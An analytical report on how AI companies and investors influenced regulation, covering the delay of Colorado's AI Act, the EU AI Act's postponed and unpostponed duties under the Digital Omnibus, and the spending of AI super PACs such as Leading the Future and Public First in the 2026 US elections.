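Opposition to the Act was largely genuine. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that the governor's budget director put the state government's own compliance costs at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and that Polis said they could reach $6 million. Polis stated his objections on the day he signed the Act, and its sponsors joined him a month later in calling for revisions. The technology trade groups lobbied openly for their members. The legislature would probably have revised the Act and postponed at least part of it even without any money from technology companies.

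Technology companies seem to have mattered more in August 2025, when many organisations with their own compliance costs were ready to settle. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators "came together", but that "big tech" did not like the liability. He was defending his own bill, and had himself made the disputed clause harsher. But if his account is right, the developers' refusal added two months to the three-month delay he had offered, and gave them another legislative session to try to remove the duties altogether.

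The large number of affected parties also helped the developers indirectly. A developer and a hospital that bought its software would each have preferred the other to be liable for a discriminatory decision, but a later start date suited both. When so many parties disagree about what a law should require, postponing it may be the only change that enough of them will accept.

Businesses have since also asked for more time to comply with the replacement law. In October 2026, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained to the attorney general about the tight schedule for his proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint is reasonable, because his deadline for adopting the rules is 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

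## The EU AI Act: duties that were postponed and duties that were not

Colorado's legislature postponed all the main duties in its AI Act together. The EU has postponed some duties in its 2024 AI Act and kept others on schedule, although business leaders asked for a pause on both. Comparing the two sets of EU duties helps to separate the effect of lobbying from other causes, because the same institutions decided on both in the same years and many of the same companies lobbied them.

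### Duties on many businesses and duties on a few

The Act's largest set of duties covers high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, for example to screen job applicants, score borrowers, mark exams or control critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and assess its compliance before selling it. Deployers, including public bodies, must follow the provider's instructions and have a competent person oversee the system.

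Nobody knows how many organisations will have these duties, but a rough estimate is 15,000 to 45,000, not counting schools, public authorities or businesses with fewer than ten employees. About 1.5 million EU businesses have ten or more employees, and around a fifth of them use AI. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and the 15,000 to 45,000 range assumes that the same share of businesses using AI have a high-risk use.

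Another set of duties applies to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the basic duties. A developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, also have the duties on testing, incidents and security that normally start at 10^25 FLOP. An open licence can exempt a developer from some of the documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk.

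These duties apply to far fewer companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The duties therefore cover at least several dozen companies, of which perhaps one or two dozen have a model with systemic risk.

### What the Omnibus moved

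The EU changed the Act's timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

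| Duty or power | Original start | Present start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
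| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The Commission can now demand documents from model developers, obtain access to their models and order changes. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect.

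Some high-risk systems may stay exempt for much longer than 16 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, confirms that a type of system first sold before the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply. Now a private employer can keep using it indefinitely if the design stays the same, although software designs rarely stay the same for long. Developers of older general-purpose models have no such exemption after August 2027.

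The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but they must still take measures to support it. The EU moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028.

The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The EU was evidently willing to add a duty within months when legislators thought the harm was obvious.

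### France, Germany and Mistral in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wanted rules for the underlying models as well. In March 2023, the two MEPs leading the work suggested that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk. In June, Parliament adopted a milder version that would have required developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts.

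Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the lobbying that accompanied this change in *Byte by byte* (2023). It counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and March was the busiest month. *Byte by byte* also reports that 84 of 97 meetings with senior Commission officials (87%) were with industry, while Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts the share for 2023 at 78%. Either figure shows that companies had far more access than anyone else, though officials can meet a lobbyist and still disagree.

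The group also obtained position papers that companies had sent to governments. Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, and only when used for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles.

The most serious threat to the model rules came from national governments. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer. According to Social Europe, Mistral put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. O was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he also sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the rules would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability.

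On 9 November 2023, officials from France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes this sudden change of position to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that on 18 November the three governments circulated a paper proposing a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the chance of success at 10% at most.

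Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding rules on 8 December, about four weeks later. The opposition therefore delayed the Act by weeks at most, but probably helped to weaken it. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks, while the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Act also lets developers do the testing themselves.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales", and the timing and the French government's own arguments are consistent with this. But Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) exaggerates when it claims that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI, because the developers of the largest models have legal duties and the Commission can fine them.

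Mistral and Aleph Alpha each spoke for itself, so neither was a third party. The French government had its own reasons for wanting a French competitor to OpenAI, and nobody needed to pay it to want one. The American developers still benefited, because two large governments were arguing for weaker rules in defense of European industry, an argument the Americans could not credibly have made themselves.

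### The code of practice

The three governments had wanted a code instead of rules, but the Act combines the two. It describes model developers' duties in fairly general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

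The clearest change between drafts of the code was to large-scale discrimination, which the first draft included among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list and kept four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say that the authorities weakened the code at each stage until its human rights protections were optional.

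Their description fits the third draft better than the final text. Under the final text, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but they do not have to assess discrimination in every case. There was also a legal argument for the narrower list, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models and small models can discriminate too. Industry pressure may have made the drafters more receptive to this argument, but the drafts alone are not enough to establish that it did.

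Developers did not win every dispute over the code. The final safety chapter normally requires developers to have independent outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The requirement restored part of what Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove from the Act in 2023.

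The code's late publication did not postpone the duties. National Technology News' *Dozens Of European Companies Urge Delay To AI Act Implementation* reports that the Commission had planned to publish the code in May 2025. It appeared about ten weeks after the deadline and 23 days before the duties began. According to Arendt, the Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate, and the duties started the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

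### The "stop the clock" letters

Companies cited the missing code as a reason to delay the whole Act. In June 2025, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, asked EU leaders to pause the Act's implementation. On 1 July, a group of European technology executives, founders and investors asked for a pause until the law was clearer, as MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports.

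Nearly 50 chief executives followed with a letter on 3 July. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Few of the signatories developed such models. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy among the signatories. China Daily also lists Mistral, which signed the code of practice later that month.

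The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 companies according to Silicon Canals, organised the letter. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, launched the initiative in February 2025, having led a funding round for Mistral in 2024. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs General Catalyst's European business, had helped to start the 2023 letter as a founding partner of the investment fund La Famiglia. La Famiglia had also invested in Mistral, and it later merged with General Catalyst. Investors in Mistral, a regulated developer, therefore helped to organise both letters.

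This makes the initiative an industry-funded third party, but the opposition to the high-risk duties was largely genuine. Airbus and BNP Paribas signed in their own names and probably expected to face compliance costs. An airline has much less reason to care about when Mistral must document its models. The organisers and Mistral may therefore have had more to do with the request to pause the model duties than most of the signatories did.

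It is hard to tell from the EU's transparency register how much anyone paid for this campaign. Companies and trade associations declare their yearly lobbying costs as a range and do not break them down by law. Trade associations also do not have to declare what each member contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the technology industry's lobbying budgets at €113 million in 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. But euro-area prices rose by about 14% over those two years, so inflation accounts for most of the 16% increase. The figures also cover lobbying on every EU law that affects technology, so some of the money would have been spent on the Digital Services Act and other rules.

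The campaign had unpaid allies as well as opponents. The Polish government had drafted its own proposals, which might use a "stop the clock" law like the one the EU had already passed for companies' sustainability duties, according to Out-Law News (2025). Six days after the chief executives' letter, 52 organisations, academics and other experts, including EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote to the Commission against any delay, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025).

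Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period, IAPP reports, but on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Cooley describes concerns from both industry and national governments about the missing standards. Under the final Omnibus, the signatories got two-thirds of the delay they had requested for high-risk uses, half for AI in regulated products, and none for general-purpose models.

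### Late standards

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were not ready, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into procedures and tests. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how a company should measure it. A provider that follows a standard the EU has recognised can normally presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

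In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but their joint committee missed the deadline. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the postponement gives the committee time to publish them.

Companies could influence the timetable through the committee. National standards bodies send experts to it, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies over charities and small firms. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over the standards. An expert who wants to slow the work can raise technical objections to draft after draft, and an outsider would find it hard to tell these from sincere ones. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 suspected AI companies of doing this in standards bodies.

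Nobody seems to have shown that companies deliberately delayed the AI Act's standards. A simpler explanation is that the committee had two years to write several standards for a new technology, when European standards often take about three. Many providers also wanted the standards finished, because without them each company has to work out for itself how to comply. Industry influence over the content of standards is better documented, but it does not imply that companies wanted them late.

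Once the EU had accepted late standards as a reason for postponement, companies that disliked the duties had more reason to slow the work on standards. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have strengthened this incentive, because the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the duties will start anyway unless the EU passes another law.

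Industry is harder to blame for the missing authorities, because governments were responsible for appointing them. Even if the standards had been finished, some countries would have had nobody to enforce the rules.

General-purpose models had neither problem by the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Developers could follow the code of practice, and the Commission's own AI Office would supervise them. The duties had also been in force for three months, and it is easier to postpone a duty before companies start to comply. The EU could still have postponed the Commission's enforcement powers, which were nine months away, but the official reasons for delaying the high-risk duties would not have justified doing so.

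So the letters are unlikely to explain the postponement on their own. Their signatories asked for the same two-year delay to both sets of duties, but only the duties that lacked standards and authorities were postponed. The standards timetable could also explain the new date of December 2027 for high-risk uses. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in late 2026, which would give companies about a year to apply the standards. The campaign may have made the Commission more willing to act, or discouraged it from publishing temporary guidance and keeping the original date. Without the paid campaign, there would probably still have been a delay, but one somewhat shorter than 16 months.

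Having more parties to regulate may have slowed preparations as well as adding objectors. The experts took less than a year to write a code for a few dozen model developers. Standards for products ranging from hiring software to medical devices had to suit thousands of providers, and 27 governments had to prepare to enforce the rules.

### What newspaper reports show about AI lobbying

Birhane and colleagues tried to describe the industry's influence more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms through which companies might capture AI regulation, in five categories such as direct influence on policy and influence over public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

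Twenty-five of the articles, used to test the list, were drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around the final AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately, then met to settle their differences. They found 249 instances in total.

| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
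|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Articles with arguments about competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

The most frequent argument in the 100 articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16. Red tape appeared in 15, followed by national interest, which includes warnings about falling behind in an AI race, and then competitiveness, with 12. The chief executives' letter of July 2025 used several of these arguments, so the list describes the AI Act campaign reasonably well.

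The large differences between the two sets show how much the results depend on the choice of articles. The researchers collected the first set because its articles seemed relevant to capture, so it contained more examples. The readers also found it hard to recognise the mechanisms consistently. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

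Some categories assume what a sceptic would want the researchers to prove. One is "Government adopting industry framing", but a government can agree with a company for its own reasons, as France may have done in 2023. Many other instances involved alleged breaches of existing privacy, copyright or competition law rather than opposition to a new rule. The mechanism closest to paid third-party opposition, recruiting small firms and other organisations to oppose a policy, was not among the ten most frequent.

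Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mainly descriptive. It does not measure the extent or causes of capture, and it cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They also warn of possible bias from their sampling and from Reuters' reporting habits. According to a comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the findings cannot establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

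The study compares AI companies with the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Drug companies have funded patient groups and think tanks and hired former officials, while fossil fuel companies have sponsored university posts and advised on courses. AI companies likewise pay for doctoral programmes, employ academics part-time and sponsor the main conferences on the harms of AI. They also control much of the computing power and data that academic researchers need, so some researchers depend on them even without a grant.

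These similarities come from earlier studies of each industry. Birhane and colleagues did not apply their 27 mechanisms to news reports about any other industry, so Snowdon's complaint about missing comparisons applies to their study too. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker when it comes to hiding known harms. Cigarette makers publicly denied what their own scientists had told them, whereas several leading AI developers have publicly warned that their technology could be extremely dangerous.

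## Political spending networks in the 2026 US elections

In the United States, companies and investors can lobby officials, as companies did over the EU's AI Act, but they can also use super PACs to influence who wins office. Two rival networks dominated AI spending on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First supports stronger safeguards. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

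### How Leading the Future is built

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake had raised a very large fund, rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, in 2024. The two networks share a strategist, according to Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed.

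Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the network. Vlasto is a former aide to Democratic politicians, and Moffatt founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes how former Targeted Victory staff are campaigning against AI laws.

The main committee raises money and passes it to two other super PACs, one for each party. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and about 99% of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI itself is not among the top donors in the filings.

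| Part of the network | What it does | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Raises money and distributes it | Its donors and its spending |
| Think Big | Supports and opposes Democrats | The same, but much of its money comes from Leading the Future |
| American Mission | Supports Republicans | The same, but much of its money comes from Leading the Future |
| Build American AI | A nonprofit that pays for advertising about AI policy | Need not publicly name its donors |

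Think Big and American Mission have names that do not suggest a connection to an AI company. A voter who sees one of their advertisements has to look up two sets of filings to trace the sponsor to Andreessen. But the filings are public, so journalists could report the donors' identities within months of the launch.

Leading the Future claimed far more money than its main committee reported. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million. Build American AI could hold some of the difference. Some may also have been pledged but not yet received, since a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed. Brockman later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor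 the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

The network may also have concealed whom it paid. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules on election money, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the main allegation that each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies. Both companies had registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) calls them shell companies.

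A complaint does not prove a violation. Campaigns often pay a consultant who hires other firms, and the FEC does not normally require campaigns to list those firms. The allegation would be much stronger with evidence that the two companies did no work of their own. The complaint concerns only who received the money, since the donors' names were already public.

### Why the advertisements seldom mentioned AI

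By August 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, most of which did not discuss AI as an issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). In the Illinois primaries in March, advertisements and leaflets paid for by the AI and crypto industries only occasionally mentioned either industry, according to Fortune (2026).

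By late February, American Mission had spent about $747,000 on advertising for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in a Texas congressional primary. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this was nearly half of all advertising spending on his behalf. The group's advertisements did not explicitly mention AI.

The most likely reason the network advertises on other issues is that AI is unpopular. In an NBC exit poll that Bloomberg cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. An advertisement about taxes or immigration probably wins more votes than one about federal AI policy, and the candidate can find out who paid for it either way. The network doesn't need to persuade voters about AI if it can help elect legislators who already agree with it or will at least listen to it.

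Most of these advertisements do not argue about a rule, so they are not manufactured opposition to one. They still leave voters poorly informed. A voter who knew that AI investors had paid for half of a candidate's advertising might ask the candidate about AI.

Build American AI was supposed to argue about AI directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its plan for a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state AI regulation. The group could keep secret who funded its advertisements about AI, whereas Leading the Future disclosed its donors but seldom mentioned AI in its advertisements.

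### Influencers and a news site

The less visible methods more closely resemble manufactured opposition. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit social media influencers. The firms sought out left-of-centre influencers. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarises the article and accuses the group of placing industry arguments in undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram.

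If the account is right, a viewer who trusted one of these influencers would have mistaken a paid argument for a personal opinion. But the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, and its headline goes beyond the campaign filings by describing the network as funded by OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company. The known donors are people from those companies. The account also does not show that any donor approved the influencer campaign.

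The campaign may well have been legal. Federal election law does not cover most advertising about policy, so a nonprofit can pay someone to discuss AI rules without reporting it as election spending. Congress could change this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government can make political spenders disclose their donors. The center supports bills that would require this disclosure and extend campaign finance rules to online political advertising.

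Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, investigated a news site that he thought was promoting the industry's views. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, reports that more than a third of the site's stories read like paid advocacy. Johnston traced the site to political consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. The site was aimed at advocacy organisations rather than voters. It may be the AI-generated site that *The Closing Window* mentions.

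The link between the site and the consultants is the best-supported part of the story. It does not prove that Leading the Future ordered or paid for the site, because consultants have several clients and could have run it for someone else. An invoice or contract naming the client would show who it was. Johnston also had his own dispute with the industry, because OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project in 2025. That is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

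### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta has its own committees and has used them mainly in state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the spending, lists Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. It also lists two committees it calls dormant, a national one with $45 million and a California one with $20 million. It puts Meta's total spending at only $1.9 million. Unspent money can still influence a legislator who expects Meta to use it, but these figures provide little basis for measuring any effect.

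Innovation Council Action is a newer nonprofit on the industry's side. Fox News reported that allies of President Trump planned to spend $100 million on the midterms through the group. An announced budget is weak evidence of actual spending, as the gap between Leading the Future's claims and its filings suggests.

### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Public First also has a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a dark money nonprofit.

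Public First discloses less about its money than Leading the Future's main committee does. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the nonprofit Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing the original donors. The article calls this ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more open. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that the nonprofit received $20 million from Anthropic and $30 million from undisclosed sources.

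Anthropic announced its support publicly. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and policy advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on elections.

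Critics say Anthropic supports rules that suit it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of stirring up fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies.

His reply deals fairly well with start-ups but not with Anthropic's large competitors. A company that already does most of what a law requires, as Anthropic said it did with SB 53, pays little to comply and may benefit if others must pay more. The benefit is probably small, since most of its main competitors had also published safety plans. Anthropic's requests to narrow SB 1047 also give the critics some support. This is a reason to treat Public First as an industry-funded third party, though it doesn't make SB 53 a bad law.

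Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stronger regulation, launched in June 2026 to counter groups like Leading the Future. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler name Shaunna Thomas as its founder in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The super PAC describes itself as a group of workers and activists, but the donor list it must file with the FEC is better evidence of who pays for its advertisements.

The group spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Another super PAC on the same side, You Can Push Back, received money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. It spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI Act, win a congressional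 primary.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines both camps' contributions and finds that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. The study argues that so much money from so few people drowns out the public, and it recommends fuller disclosure and stricter separation between candidates and outside groups. The total shows how much the industry could spend, but it is less informative about any one rule, because some donors wanted the rules that others were paying to stop. The study also claims that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but a single case study cannot establish this.

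### What the election tallies counted

Counts of the November results differ on how successful Leading the Future was. Bloomberg counted every congressional candidate each network backed. Sledge, for The Intercept, looked at where the money went before election day, and TechCrunch separated out Leading the Future's spending on primaries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined AI and crypto money and examined the closest contests.

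| Tally | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | All congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future | 41 of 48 elected, with two races uncalled, on at least $54 million |
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | All congressional candidates backed by Public First | 10 of 17 elected, on more than $63 million by the group's own figures |
| The Intercept, by Sledge | Direct spending by AI super PACs up to late October | 5% went to contested general-election races |
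| TechCrunch, in UA.News | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | $27.4 million |
| White | Competitive general-election races with AI or crypto money, called by 4 November | The side with that money lost 9 of 12 |

The spending totals for Leading the Future are compatible. TechCrunch's $27.4 million covers the primaries, and Sataua reports another $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, which together make about $35 million. The other $19 million in Bloomberg's total probably includes late advertising, state races and other costs. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race alone.

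Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one House candidate in New York, Alex Bores. If TechCrunch's figure for Leading the Future is right, Public First spent only about $23 million of the $50.7 million. Its own total of $63 million must therefore include much that Sledge did not count, such as general-election advertising, transfers to other committees or the nonprofit's policy work.

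White's count seems to contradict Bloomberg's, but most of the money in it came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. Of the nine losses she lists, only the South Carolina Senate race involved money from Leading the Future or its close affiliate. The AI money in the other races came from different groups, including Public First in Alabama. Her count is good evidence that technology money did badly in close races, but it provides little evidence about Leading the Future in particular.

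### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, whose candidates won 91% of their races overall but only 56% (10 of 18) of the competitive ones, where money might have changed the result. They won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites.

Leading the Future's 41 wins are consistent with its money having had no effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that it backed 40 favourites who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight candidates who each had a 50% chance. Without any help from the money, it could expect

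40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2 wins

If its advertising raised the chance of winning each close race from 50% to 60%, a large effect, the expected total would rise only to 44. Luck alone could easily change the total by more than that, so a count of wins cannot show whether the advertising worked.

Public First's lower win rate does not prove that it spent badly. It backed fewer candidates, spending about $3.7 million on each compared with Leading the Future's $1.1 million, and fought several contested primaries. Its Republican candidates also ran in a poor year for their party. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall*. The main Republican super PAC for the Senate spent over $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

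The same swing makes the South Carolina result hard to interpret. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Trump had carried by 18. The money may have helped Andrews by drawing attention to an unpopular industry. But Republicans lost elsewhere without AI money, so it's impossible to say how many votes Graham lost because of the spending.

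Even a clear victory for a network's candidate may be weak evidence of voters' views on AI. In a Florida House race, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm backed his challenger. Moskowitz won, but voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to prefer one party's candidate. A candidate may also disappoint a sponsor after winning. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed.

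### How to tell whether the spending deterred legislators

The main purpose of this spending may be to deter legislators rather than to win seats. White thinks Fairshake's influence in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of it. A super PAC could lose most of its close races and still delay a rule if a few legislators decided that sponsoring it was too risky. Blocking a bill also takes fewer votes than passing one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. The same threshold makes it harder for his network to pass the federal law it wants.

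There are signs that many legislators were not afraid of AI super PACs. Rutinel and Wiener both won seats in Congress after sponsoring well-known AI laws. Illinois, where Leading the Future spent more than $1 million on one Democratic House candidate, adopted its own frontier AI law in 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who supports regulation, told Politico that politicians no longer seemed to fear the network (*Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

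These examples are biased towards legislators who spoke up. A legislator who quietly dropped a bill in January would not appear among the candidates who campaigned on AI safety in November. The best direct evidence would be a draft bill that its sponsor abandoned soon after a super PAC warned them, with emails or staff testimony giving the reason. Several such cases in different states would be more convincing than one, since a single sponsor might have had other doubts about the bill.

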